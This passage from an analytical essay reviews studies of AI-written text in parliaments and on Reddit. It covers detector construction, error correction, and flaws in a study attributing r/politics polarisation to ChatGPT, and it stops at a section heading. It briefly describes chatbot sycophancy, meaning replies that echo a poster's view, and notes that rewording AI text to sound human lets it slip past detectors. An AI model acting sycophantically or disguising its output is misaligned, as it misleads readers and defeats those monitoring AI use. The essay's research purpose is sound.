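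Styles can still spread, despite the Swiss result. The congressional study, *When Congress moves from evidence to intuition*, describes how members of the public who replied to politicians tended to match the politicians' tone, answering factual language with factual language. Researchers studying AI should therefore test for spillover rather than assume that it does or doesn't happen.

Following the same people over time removes the effect of newcomers, but it can also remove part of AI's effect. Fake personas will usually post from new accounts, which such a study would leave out. If AI text drives careful writers away, the change in who takes part is itself the damage. Researchers should therefore report both the overall average and the result for people who took part throughout.

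### Changes of topic and moderation

A forum's average toxicity also depends on what its members discuss. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) reports a mean toxicity on Reddit of 0.37 for discussions of racial politics and 0.26 for discussions of education and parental rights. If a forum covered only those two topics and the share of comments about racial politics rose from 10% to 30%, its average would rise from 0.271 to 0.293 without either discussion becoming more hostile. Giving each topic a fixed weight, much as Aroyehun and his co-authors did, solves this problem.

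Moderation is harder to allow for, because comments that moderators delete may never reach the researchers. A forum can look more civil because people are behaving better or because moderators are deleting more. Moderation was also changing around the time of ChatGPT's release. Avalle and his co-authors note that Twitter stopped enforcing its policy on misleading COVID-19 information on 23 November 2022, a week before the release. Reddit had announced plans in October 2022 to automate more of its moderation, so any comparison of its r/politics forum before and after ChatGPT has to take those plans into account. The best evidence would come from forums that kept the same rules throughout, or from archives that copied comments before moderators could delete them.

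### The missing baseline for reciprocity

Neither record shows whether people answered each other's arguments. The congressional method averages the words in a passage, so it ignores their order and what earlier speakers said. A senator who carefully rebuts an opponent's figures could get the same score as one who reads similar figures to an empty chamber. Perspective likewise scores each comment without the one it replies to. Avalle and his co-authors measure participation by dividing the number of different users by the number of comments in each part of a thread. On this measure, ten people who ignore each other score higher than two who argue a point through.

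The toxicity record doesn't measure justification either. "Close the street because I say so" gives no real reason, but it is not particularly toxic. The congressional score comes closer, but a politician can use many evidence words without linking any evidence to a demand.

The debates missing from these scores are still in the archives. The Congressional Record preserves speeches in order, and archived threads from Usenet and Reddit preserve who replied to whom. Researchers could use an LLM to score reciprocity in debates from before 2022, over enough years to show whether it was already falling.

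## How much parliamentary and Reddit text AI writes

If a forum's scores fall below their old trend after 2022, researchers need to know how much of the text AI wrote, because the AI share limits how far AI text can have moved the average directly. If people write as they did before,

change in average = AI share × (average score of AI texts − average score of human texts).

Level of justification is scored from 0 to 3, so the average scores of AI and human texts can differ by at most 3. If AI writes 1% of a forum's texts, those texts can lower the forum's average by at most 0.03. If the average fell by 0.2, most of the fall must then have come from a confounder or from a change in how people write. If AI writes 30% of the texts, they would only have to score 0.67 lower than human texts on average to account for the whole fall.

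Researchers can't rely on writers to disclose AI use. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, 2026) searched thousands of British and Swedish parliamentary texts for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model", and read the matches. Nobody had disclosed using an LLM, so they had to estimate the share of LLM-generated text with an AI-text detector.

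### Building a detector for parliamentary text

The team built one detector for English and one for Swedish, in five steps:

1. Take 1,400 texts from each parliament, published from 2014 to 2020 (for Sweden, up to mid-2021), before chatbots were common.
2. Have Google's Gemini summarise each text, then have an LLM write a new text from the summary alone. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions and half of the English ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the other half.
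3. Split all the texts into paragraphs and drop those shorter than 30 words.
4. Give every word, and every pair of neighbouring words, a weight. It starts at (AI count − human count) / (AI count + human count), so a word that occurs 30 times in AI paragraphs and 10 times in human ones starts at 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes.
5. Add up the weights in a new paragraph, plus a constant. If the total is zero or more, label the paragraph as AI text.

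The detector doesn't depend on a few telltale words. British politicians and officials tended to write "UK" where the models wrote "United Kingdom", but changing this in one AI paragraph only cut its total score from 13.6 to 8.8. Replacing several more words cut it to 2.94, which is still on the AI side. Asking Gemini to make the paragraph sound more human produced some versions that the detector missed, with scores of about −0.3, but these were also much shorter.

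The English detector correctly classified 95.0% of the paragraphs held back from training, and the Swedish one 97.2%. The English detector wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human paragraphs as AI-written, and the Swedish one 4.3%. Both probably catch a smaller share of AI text in real use, because the AI paragraphs in this test came from the same models and prompts as those in the training data. A politician might use a different model or edit its output.

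### Westminster and the Riksdag

Suvanto and her co-authors then ran the detectors on 4,209 British texts and 13,565 Swedish ones from a period ending in April 2026. They first classified each text as a whole, then classified its paragraphs separately and counted the text if the detectors flagged at least one. They ignored paragraphs whose totals were too close to zero to be reliable.

| UK year | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged | Swedish session | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
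|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | | | |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.66% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 2024–25 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
| 2026 | 2.12% | 15.45% | 2025–26 | 6.47% | 9.43% |

People must have written all of the British texts flagged in 2021 and nearly all of those flagged in 2022, because ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The rates imply about 18 false alarms among 770 texts in 2021 and about 27 among a similar number in 2022, a difference that chance could explain. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026), a press release about the study, reports that 243 British texts contained AI-assisted content. The yearly rates add up to that total only if it includes the roughly 45 false alarms from 2021 and 2022. The release also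 gives 15.0% for 2026, slightly below the paper's figure.

The rise to 15.45% is too large to be due to chance, even though the 2026 figure covers only four months and about 330 texts. The whole-text figure for 2026 is much less reliable because it is based on about seven texts. In Sweden, the whole-text rate rose from one of about 3,000 texts to about 200 of a similar number, which is strong evidence that AI use has grown.

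The Swedish figures cover motions, which are proposals from members of parliament, while the British figures cover written statements, which ministers use to announce policy or report on government business. The Edinburgh release and Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* both call the British statements motions. Civil servants draft many of these statements, so the British figures are weak evidence of how backbench MPs write. The government also changed in July 2024. The new ministers and advisers might write in a way that triggers the detector more often, but that would not explain why the rate nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026.

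Text length affects the paragraph figures too. If the detector wrongly flags 0.2% of human paragraphs, a human-written text with 12 paragraphs has a 2.4% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with 24 has a 4.7% chance. If statements got longer, the share flagged would rise even if no one used AI. The share of texts that contain AI writing is also much larger than AI's share of all the writing. British statements averaged about 12 paragraphs, so if each flagged statement in 2026 had only one AI paragraph, AI wrote about 1.3% of the paragraphs that year.

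Neither figure covers spoken debate, which the DQI was designed to score. The team avoided transcripts because they contain traces of spontaneous speech that are hard to make an LLM imitate well enough to train a detector. For speeches in the House of Commons, the evidence is much cruder.

### "I rise to speak" and the surge in written questions

The Labour MP Mike Reader and his staff play "ChatGPT bingo", listening for phrases that suggest a chatbot wrote a speech. Reader's main example is "I rise to speak". PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI To Do Their Jobs* counted 601 uses of the phrase in Hansard by members of both Houses in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same months of 2024 and 227 in 2023.

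The 2024 count is low partly because Parliament did not sit during the general election campaign, so 2023 is the better comparison. The phrase was still 2.6 times as common in 2025 as in 2023. Chatbots are a plausible reason, but MPs used the phrase long before they had chatbots, and some of the hundreds of new members who arrived in 2024 may have copied it from colleagues because they were unsure how to begin a speech. The count will also become less useful now that MPs know about it, because they can easily delete the four-word phrase from their drafts.

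Written questions, which MPs send to government departments to get information or press for action, have increased even more visibly. Hansard Society's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026) reports an average of 296 per sitting day from 2010 to 2024. This rose to 317 in the second half of 2024, 451 in the first half of 2025 and 604 in the second half. Government sources quoted in Sky News' *number of written questions to government departments doubles in a year* blame AI, pointing to questions so obscure or generic that they doubt an MP thought of them. No MP admitted to Sky that AI had written any of the questions.

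The Hansard Society lists AI as one of seven possible causes, along with larger staffs, easier online submission and websites that rank MPs by activity. Sir Alan Campbell, the Leader of the House, suggested another in the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said that four in five MPs have less than six years' experience and may be using questions to get used to the job, but that he had no concrete evidence for this. The Hansard Society found that sessions after earlier elections were not unusually busy. However, those elections brought in fewer new members.

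Clerks have also become more lenient, but this can't be the main cause of the rise in questions. They used to query about 25% of questions before accepting them. A senior clerk told the House of Commons Procedure Committee that this fell to 15% in the 2024–26 session and 6% in the current one, a deliberate response to the volume of questions. Even if every queried question had been blocked, the change would have raised the number accepted from 75 to 94 in every 100, an increase of only a quarter, while the number of questions doubled.

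A rise in the number of parliamentary questions an MP submits is weak evidence of AI use. Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative first elected in 2024, submitted 150 questions in the second half of that year and 1,683 in the same months of 2025. He told the House of Commons Procedure Committee that he keeps a running list on his phone and finds it quicker to write questions himself than to teach an LLM the clerks' preferred wording. If his account is accurate, he increased his output more than tenfold without needing AI.

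The House of Lords provides a rough comparison group. Peers can use the same chatbots, yet Sky found no great change in the number of questions they asked. This suggests that access to AI was not enough to cause the surge, although peers also have a lower daily limit and don't need constituents' votes. The Irish Examiner's *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* reports that questions are also rising in Ireland, from just over 40,400 in the first seven months of 2025 to about 50,000 in the same months of 2026. Ireland had a general election in November 2024, so a new intake may partly explain the rise there too.

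A detector would struggle to establish how many written parliamentary questions AI wrote, because many are a single sentence and short texts are the hardest to classify. Clerks also edit the questions into a standard form, which can remove traces of the original author, human or AI.

### Reddit from 2022 to 2024

Reddit comments are often longer, and researchers have many more of them. For *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) collected 38 million comments from 51 subreddits (Reddit communities) between January 2022 and December 2024.

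The Reddit study used Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that needs no labelled examples from Reddit. A small language model estimates how probable a comment's wording is, and the detector compares this with the probability of slightly altered versions. LLMs tend to choose probable words, so altering AI text usually lowers its probability more than altering human text does.

To avoid false alarms, La Cava and his co-authors examined only comments of at least 250 tokens (roughly 190 words) and counted a comment as AI text only if the detector gave it at least a 99% probability of being AI-written. The length cutoff left 9 million comments, about 24% of the total.

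The highest monthly shares were in communities that have little to do with politics:

| Subreddit | Highest monthly share | Month |
|---|---|---|
| r/teenagers | 8.46% | February 2023 |
| r/malefashionadvice | 7.69% | July 2023 |
| r/askscience | 6.33% | July 2023 |
| r/funny | 3.13% | May 2023 |
| r/politics | 1.28% | September 2023 |

The highest figure is the least trustworthy because the detector was already flagging comments in r/teenagers before ChatGPT's release. The flagged comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation, and La Cava and colleagues think older text-generating software wrote them. But teenagers may have written them, and the detector may have flagged them because repetitive text is easy for a language model to predict, whoever wrote it.

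The r/politics figure was the highest for comments among the five discussion communities. Another of the five was r/changemyview, where members invite others to argue them out of an opinion. La Cava and his co-authors suggest that people go to such communities to express their own views. Posts that start a discussion were a little different, with 3.45% of the long ones in r/changemyview flagged in the third quarter of 2024. Members may be more willing to let a chatbot write the opening post than the replies.

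The share of comments flagged as AI-written can understate how much AI text readers see. In the discussion communities, flagged comments averaged 419 words, compared with 253 for the rest. If the same was true in r/politics, AI wrote about 2.1% of the words in long r/politics comments in the peak month. In two months between August and October 2024, flagged comments in r/politics also got significantly better votes than human ones, which may have placed them higher on the page.

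The estimate depends heavily on the detector's settings. Lowering the probability required to count text as AI-written from 99% to 95% doubled the estimated overall share. An earlier study by Sun and colleagues used a different kind of detector on 982,000 Reddit posts from 2022 to mid-2024 and put the AI share at around 2.5%. The same study estimated about 40% for articles on Medium and Quora, so a figure from one site is a poor guide to another. A figure from 2024 may also be a poor guide to 2026, given how fast the parliamentary shares have risen since.

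### Correcting for false alarms and misses

The formula for an LLM coder's errors also works for a detector, with the false-positive rate (the proportion of human texts it flags) in place of 1 − specificity. Solved for the true share, it becomes

true share = (detected share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

For Westminster in 2026, the detected share is 15.45%, and the 2021 statements provide a false-positive rate of 2.35%. The sensitivity for real statements is unknown. If it is 90%, the true share is

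(15.45 − 2.35) / (90 − 2.35) = 14.9%.

If ministers' staff edit AI drafts so thoroughly that the detector catches only half of them, the true share is 27.5%. For 2022, if the detector catches 90% of AI text, the same correction lowers the figure from 3.51% to 1.3%, which could be explained by sampling error in the false-positive rate.

The correction matters even more when the detected share is small. These are the true shares that would be consistent with the peak of 1.28% in r/politics:

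| False-positive rate | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

A sensitivity of 20% is plausible for a detector set to flag only the clearest cases. AI text could have directly lowered the forum's average justification score by up to 0.18 at the top of this range, but by only about 0.01 at the bottom. A study of quality in r/politics therefore needs to estimate its own detector's error rates. Researchers could estimate the false-positive rate from comments posted between January and October 2022. To estimate the sensitivity, they could have several LLMs write replies to real threads and measure what share the detector flags.

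Suvanto and her co-authors show that if they use only parliamentary paragraphs whose totals are at least 8 away from zero, the false-positive rate for 2021 is close to zero and they can still classify about 90% of the British texts. But this stricter setting also misses more AI text, so it becomes more important to account for sensitivity.

### When models and people write alike

The correction works only if the two error rates stay the same, and both are likely to change. Newer models may write in a less recognisable style, and users can ask for one, as the test with Gemini showed. Either would lower the sensitivity. Spillover can raise the false-positive rate by making people's own writing more like AI text. La Cava and his co-authors cite research suggesting that AI is already influencing how people write.

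Suppose a detector starts with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and the true AI share in a forum is 10%. It flags 10.8% of comments, and correcting for those error rates gives the true 10%. Two years later the true share has doubled to 20%, but the sensitivity has fallen to 40% and the false-positive rate has risen to 4%. The detector now flags 0.4 × 20% + 0.04 × 80% = 11.2%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 10.5%, so the estimate barely changes even though the true share has doubled.

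The opposite mistake is also possible. If the true share stays at 10% and the sensitivity stays at 90%, but people pick up enough AI phrasing to raise the false-positive rate to 7%, the detector flags 15.3% of comments. The old correction then gives an estimate of 15.1%. A researcher would report that AI use had risen by half when only human style had changed. This error would be particularly misleading in a study of debate quality, because the study would count spillover into human writing as AI text.

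Even if the new error rates were known, small errors in the detected share would matter more as the sensitivity and the false-positive rate got closer together, because the correction divides by the difference between them. An error of one percentage point in the detected share shifts the estimate by 1.1 points when the rates are 90% and 2%, but by 10 points when they are 30% and 20%. If the two rates are equal, the detector flags the same proportion of comments whatever the true share is.

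The new rates are hard to measure. Researchers can correct an LLM coder by having people score a fresh sample from each period, but they can't check an AI-text detector that way. Suvanto and her co-authors cite studies in which people trying to identify AI text were right 50 to 55% of the time, about the same as guessing. Old archives don't help either, because they only show how people wrote before they had read much AI text.

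Researchers need new writing whose origin they know. Each year they could ask some forum members to write comments under supervision without a chatbot, and others to write with whatever models are popular at the time. They could use the supervised comments to measure how often the detector flags people who have picked up AI phrasing, and the assisted comments to measure how much AI text it misses.

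## Reddit's r/politics before and after ChatGPT

La Cava and colleagues classified at most 1.28% of long r/politics comments as AI text in any month up to the end of 2024. Yet Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* that, within three months of ChatGPT's release, the language of the forum's liberal and conservative users moved further apart, while comments became less hostile and less toxic.

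The team collected 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 authors. They compared September to November 2022 with December 2022 to February 2023, then subtracted the change between the same months a year earlier to account for seasonal habits. This is a difference-in-differences design with the same forum a year earlier as the control group. The study includes only people who had posted between 1 June and 1 December 2021, so newcomers could not drive the results, but this also excludes any fake persona with a newer account.

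### What the scores measure

Political slant runs from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). Wang and colleagues calculated it from words and phrases that Democrats and Republicans used at different rates in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" moves a comment's score toward the liberal end, and "gas prices" moves it toward the conservative end. At least half of all comments score exactly zero.

The measure picks up topics as well as opinions, since someone who mocks Republicans for complaining about gas prices still uses a Republican phrase. The team compared it with seven machine-learning measures of political leaning and found positive, statistically significant links with all of them, but with almost seven million comments, even a tiny link is significant. The strongest of the seven accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in slant, a correlation of about 0.03.

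The study measured toxicity with Detoxify, an open model that predicts the share of readers who would call a comment toxic. The average score is 0.173 but the median is 0.003, so a minority of very toxic comments accounts for most of the average.

The hostility score is calculated more like the congressional score for evidence and intuition. The researchers averaged the vectors of a comment's words and measured how close the result was to the vector for "hate". In earlier tests, this method matched experts' judgments on 74% of comments. A comment that condemns a hate crime could also score as hostile, so the forum's average may depend partly on the news.

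These are the changes that the study attributes to ChatGPT:

| Measure | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors | Standard deviation across comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant | −0.0030 | +0.0026 | 0.035 |
| Hostility | −0.0039 | −0.0043 | 0.121 |
| Toxicity | −0.0022 | −0.0017 | 0.325 |

All of the changes are small. The fall in toxicity is equivalent to two comments in every thousand going from the highest possible score to zero. Wang and colleagues say it is enough to move a median comment into the least toxic 20% of its group, but that is because so many comments score close to zero. A comment at the 25th percentile scores 0.001, which is 0.002 below the median.

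The 95% intervals for toxicity also include zero (−0.0046 to 0.0002 for liberal-leaning authors and −0.0035 to 0.0001 for conservative-leaning ones). When the team averaged each author's comments by day, which gives less weight to prolific commenters, toxicity fell by 0.0033 in both groups, and both decreases were significant. Scores for anger, fear, sadness and surprise hardly changed.

### How the labels could create polarisation

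The evidence for polarisation has a serious flaw. Wang and colleagues labelled users as liberal- or conservative-leaning by the average slant of their comments from June through November 2021. That period includes all three "before" months in the comparison year.

Labels like these lead to regression to the mean. If a hundred people each roll a die and a researcher picks out those who got a five or a six, that group's average is about 5.5. On their next roll it will be about 3.5, though nothing about the people or the dice has changed. Similarly, some authors got a conservative label because they happened to discuss gas prices in October 2021. Their later comments would look more moderate even if their opinions and habits stayed the same.

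The figures below, reconstructed from the published coefficients, show how each group's slant changed from autumn 2021. They compare the same authors over time.

| Period | Liberal-leaning | Conservative-leaning | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–November 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 | −0.0058 |
| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 | −0.0063 |
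| December 2022–February 2023 | +0.0042 | −0.0023 | −0.0065 |

The gap between the groups shrank by 0.0058 as soon as the labelling period ended, and then stayed about the same. After ChatGPT's release it shrank by another 0.0002. The reported polarisation of 0.0056 is the difference between these two changes, so it comes almost entirely from the year before ChatGPT existed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the groups departed from the previous year's pattern but did not diverge in absolute terms.

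To rule out other explanations, they repeated the analysis with three false release dates. They point out that none of these tests shows polarisation before ChatGPT. But a sound design should find roughly no effect at a false date, and two of the three tests found effects as large as the main one, in the opposite direction. Regression to the mean predicts this pattern from where the labelling period falls in each test:

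| Date tested | Where the labelling period falls | Estimated change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Actual release | Before the date, in the comparison year | +0.0056 |
| One year earlier | Before the date, in the year tested | −0.0063 |
| Six months earlier | After the date, in the comparison year | −0.0056 |
| Midterm elections, 8 November 2022 | On both sides of the date, in the comparison year | +0.0005 |

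When the labelling period covers both sides of the date, the distortion largely cancels out, and so does the effect.

The results for different kinds of author are also consistent with regression to the mean. The estimated shift was largest among authors with the most extreme labels (−0.0146 for liberals and +0.0112 for conservatives), and about four times as large among the 90% of authors who commented least as among the rest. An average based on a few comments is more likely to be extreme by chance, so these authors should regress most.

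Wang and colleagues instead suggest that these less active authors had started using ChatGPT, because their comments were about three words longer and looked more machine-written than expected from the previous year's pattern. This evidence also comes from the comparison year. In the winter of ChatGPT's release, less active liberal-leaning authors wrote comments 0.2 words shorter than in the autumn, and less active conservative-leaning authors wrote comments 0.1 words longer. The study's AI-text detector rated both groups' comments as slightly more human than before.

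ChatGPT may still have affected polarisation. To find out, researchers could label authors using comments written before both years' comparison periods, such as in the first half of 2021. They could also repeat the original analysis for earlier years. If similar "polarisation" appeared in 2018, the labels would be the cause.

### The election that happened in only one of the years

The civility results are more credible because they don't depend on the labels in the same way. During the winter of ChatGPT's release, hostility fell by 0.0041 and toxicity by 0.0027 among liberal-leaning authors, and by 0.0045 and 0.0014 among conservative-leaning ones. Both hardly changed in the comparison year.

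The US midterm elections took place 22 days before ChatGPT's release, so the "before" months of 2022 include most of an election campaign and the "after" months include none. There were no midterms in 2021. If people argue more bitterly during a campaign and calm down afterwards, the study would attribute the improvement to ChatGPT.

The researchers' midterm test doesn't settle whether the election explains the change, because it covers only slant and stops three weeks after the vote. They report no false-date tests for hostility or toxicity. The same Reddit users were no more toxic in autumn 2022 than in autumn 2021, which is some evidence against the election explanation. But the uncertainty in that comparison is about as large as the effect itself, and a gradual decline in toxicity could have hidden a rise during the campaign.

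The election is one of several possible confounders. The Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, and in December a congressional committee recommended that prosecutors charge Donald Trump. Wang and colleagues attribute a brief rightward shift in slant to the committee's recommendation, which suggests that news events can affect their scores. Another possible confounder is that Reddit was planning to automate more of its moderation.

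The design compares four averages, one for each period in each year, so a larger sample would not help. Millions of comments make those averages precise, but they don't show how much the change from autumn to winter normally varies between years. If it often varies by 0.003, a difference of 0.002 is not unusual. Researchers could measure that variation directly, because r/politics has existed since 2007. The 2018 midterms would be a particularly useful comparison. If toxicity fell about as much that winter as it did after ChatGPT's release, ChatGPT would explain little of the later fall.

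### What counted as an AI comment

Wang and colleagues found that comments they classed as human also became more civil. They suggest that polite AI comments changed the forum's norms and that people adapted. This would be an important example of spillover, but the finding depends on accurately telling human comments from AI ones.

The team used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to classify comments as AI-assisted or human. According to its description on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the detector was built to recognise text from GPT-2, a much older model, and may be inaccurate on text from ChatGPT. It estimates the probability that a human wrote each comment. The team classed the lowest-scoring 30% as AI-assisted and the rest as human.

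A fixed percentage like this would label 30% of comments as AI-assisted even in a forum where nobody used AI. If the true AI share was 1.28%, about 96% of the comments in the "AI-assisted" group would be written by humans, even with a detector that caught every AI comment. The "human" group contains most of the forum's comments, so it's not surprising that its results closely resemble those for all comments.

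The scores show that the detector does not work on such short text. Almost three quarters of the comments got a human probability below 0.5, which would normally count as AI text, though most of the study period was before ChatGPT's release. The median comment has 21 words, while OpenAI recommends at least 1,000 characters, or about 200 words. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran the same detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts of at least 1,000 characters, and it flagged only 1.7%. Shorter posts were more likely to be flagged.

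The detector can also miss real AI text. Wang and colleagues reproduce a comment whose author says it contains ChatGPT's answers. The detector gave it a 0.13 probability of being written by a human. A quarter of comments score below 0.009 and half below 0.165, so the cut-off for the lowest 30% is probably around 0.04 or lower, which would have classified this comment as human.

Such errors depend on comment length, which undermines the team's argument that they are random and average out over millions of comments. Even random errors would make the "human" and "AI-assisted" groups more alike, which is a serious problem when the aim is to compare them. The errors don't affect the overall civility results, which don't use the classification.

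Another weakness of the claim about human comments is that it rests on a simple before-and-after comparison, without even the previous year as a control. Hostility fell by almost the same amount when conservatives replied to other conservatives (0.0058) as when they replied to liberals (0.0055). Either polite AI text or the end of an election campaign might have reduced hostility equally in both cases.

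### How much AI text it would take

The AI share offers a separate check on the civility findings. Suppose AI wrote 1.28% of comments, none of them was at all toxic, and people wrote exactly as before. The average would change by

0.0128 × (0 − 0.173) = −0.0022.

That equals the whole fall in toxicity among liberal-leaning authors and is slightly more than the fall among conservative-leaning ones. It is also close to the largest direct effect AI text could have had at that share. But the share is a peak from September 2023, six months after this study's data end, and AI comments probably had some toxicity. If their toxicity averaged 0.05, the fall would be 0.0016.

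The study's other estimates would need a larger AI share:

| Reported fall in toxicity | Share needed if AI comments score 0 | Share needed if they score 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0017 (conservative-leaning authors) | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 0.0022 (liberal-leaning authors) | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.0033 (both groups, averaged by author and day) | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| 0.0105 (neutral authors, averaged by author and day) | 6.1% | 8.5% |

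These figures assume that all groups started from the same average of 0.173. The neutral authors' result is also less impressive than it looks, because their toxicity rose by 0.0060 in the comparison year and fell by only 0.0045 in the year of ChatGPT's release.

The fall in hostility is harder to attribute directly to AI-written comments. If those comments scored 0.438, among the least hostile quarter, they would be 0.066 below average, and AI would have to write about 6% of comments to lower the average by 0.004. AI-written comments cannot directly explain the change in slant. At an AI share of 1.28%, liberal-leaning authors' AI comments would have to be 0.23 more liberal than their other comments, or almost seven standard deviations, to account for it.

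Any fall beyond the direct effect must have another cause. One possibility is AI use that detectors missed. If the detector behind the 1.28% estimate caught only a fifth of AI text and wrongly flagged 0.1% of human comments, the true share would have been 5.9%, enough to explain most of the figures in the table. Another possibility is spillover, but people would have had to adapt quickly, when perhaps one comment in eighty came from AI. In La Cava and colleagues' data, about 2% of active users produced all the detected AI text. The third possibility is a cause unrelated to AI, most obviously the election.

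Researchers could test these two explanations by comparing individual threads. If AI comments make human commenters more polite, people should become more polite after an AI comment appears in a thread than in similar threads without one. If the election was responsible, toxicity should have fallen just as much in threads with no AI text. Either test would need a much better detector of AI text.

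### A study of Reddit with better controls

A study of a different question shows how to fix some of these problems. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) examined whether people stopped asking strangers for advice once they could ask a chatbot. Earlier studies of Reddit and the programming site Stack Overflow had reported that the number of questions fell by 8% to 25%.

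They counted monthly posts in 26 communities that give factual advice, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport. Their controls were 90 hobby communities of similar size, such as r/knitting, where people mostly share projects that a chatbot can't replace. They compared the period from December 2021 through May 2022 with the same months a year later. Anything that affected all of Reddit, such as a change in its moderation tools, should have affected both groups.

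Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the controls. The increase could be due to chance, but the 95% interval excludes any fall larger than 3.4%.

They then ran the same analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect. For the advice communities, the average result was close to zero, as it should be. But six communities for casual curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, had lost an average of 18% of their posts a year relative to the controls at those earlier dates. Their posts also fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release (p = 0.002), so that drop is not strong evidence that people were asking a chatbot instead.

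Ibrahim and Zaki criticise studies that compare communities only with themselves a year earlier, because the estimate then includes any long-running trend. Wang and colleagues' study has this weakness. Ibrahim and Zaki's own 3.4% limit may also be too strict, because individual dates among the 66 gave anything from a 12% fall to a 10% rise for the advice communities.

Steady totals could still hide a fall in human posts if AI posts had filled the gap. To check, the researchers measured how much AI text it would take to shift a detector's average score:

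1. Take 300 real posts from before ChatGPT and have four LLMs write new ones from the same titles.
2. Run the detector on both sets and measure the difference between their average scores. For GPT-4o it was 2.48 points.
3. Score real posts from 2021–22 and 2024–25, and measure how much more the average rose in advice communities than in hobby communities. The answer was 0.053 points.
4. Divide the second difference by the first: 0.053 / 2.48 = 2.1%.

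The AI share had therefore grown by about 2 percentage points more in the advice communities, or 3.4 points if the text came from the hardest model to detect. Earlier work on Reddit had reported falls in human posts of 8.3% or more, and the results rule out a fall of 8.3% as long as the difference in AI growth is below 5.1 points. Three of the four models gave intervals that extend slightly past 5.1 points, so this check is reassuring but not conclusive.

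The method does not label individual posts as AI or human. If the detector is biased against some group of writers, the bias cancels out as long as it stays the same, but not if different people start writing or if people pick up AI phrasing more in one group of communities than in the other.

AI comments were harder to detect. Fast-DetectGPT, which La Cava and colleagues also used, could reliably detect only GPT-4o's comments. For the newest model, it rated an AI comment as more likely to be AI-written than a human one just 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A second detector could also recognise comments by Claude Sonnet 4, and its results showed no sign that AI comments had grown faster in the advice communities. But both detectors could have missed comments by the other two models. This makes undetected AI use in r/politics more plausible, although La Cava and colleagues examined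 only long comments, which are easier to classify.

A similar study of r/politics could use hobby communities to account for changes across Reddit, but they would not show how an election affects political debate. Other forums about US politics would show this, but their members can use chatbots too. The best available design would probably combine comparisons to hobby communities and to earlier midterm years.

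### Polite replies that answer nothing

Wang and colleagues also report that AI-assisted replies moved further towards the slant of the original post than human replies did, even when the poster and replier had opposite leanings. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever a user gives them.

This result is hard to trust because the comments they classified as AI-assisted were longer, and a longer reply is more likely to repeat a partisan phrase from the post. A reply to a post about gas prices will probably mention gas prices, whoever wrote it and whatever it argues.

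La Cava and colleagues used a stricter detector and provide better evidence about tone. In discussion communities, AI comments showed less conflict than human ones and more admiration or appreciation, but also less emotional support and fewer references to shared experience. AI comments therefore seem more polite, but it is less clear that they agree more.

If they do both, common measures of debate quality could move in opposite directions. Suppose the parent argues for the school-street closure in the town's online forum and gets ten replies. Six agree with her and four object, and two of the objections address her argument about accidents. Four of the ten replies are on topic, respectful and reasoned, so they count as reciprocal under Esau and Friess's rule. Five more people then each post a courteous paragraph, written by a chatbot, that restates the parent's case.

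| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are on topic, respectful and reasoned | 4 of 10 (40%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Replies that deal with an argument they oppose | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |

Average toxicity would also fall. The DQI's score for respect towards other people's demands would not change, because coders leave it blank when a speaker obviously agrees. A researcher who looked only at toxicity and reciprocity would conclude that the debate had improved, even though nobody had answered the baker.

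Echoing could also weaken the objections. If the baker asks a chatbot to draft her reply, it might praise the parent's concern for children and mention only at the end that access to shops matters too. As with Harman's reply to Lait, courtesy alone could earn her reply the top code for respecting a counterargument.

A lower toxicity score is not enough to show that people are treating opposing arguments with more respect. Researchers would need to code each reply together with the post it answers, recording whether it disagrees and whether it addresses the other person's reasons. They should then report the share of all replies that do both, so that a surge in polite agreement lowers the figure.

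## Randomised experiments with AI in group discussions

The r/politics study could not separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the midterm elections, because the same users lived through both. Random assignment avoids this problem. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide which discussion groups get a chatbot, an election affects both sets of groups alike. Apart from the chatbot, the two sets differ only by chance, and with enough groups those differences become small. The researcher also knows which groups had AI, so doesn't need a detector.

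Random assignment protects only the comparison between groups that were given the chatbot and groups that were not. Members of a group with the chatbot still choose whether to use it, so differences between those who used it and those who ignored it may reflect the kind of people who made each choice.

### Four tools in groups of five

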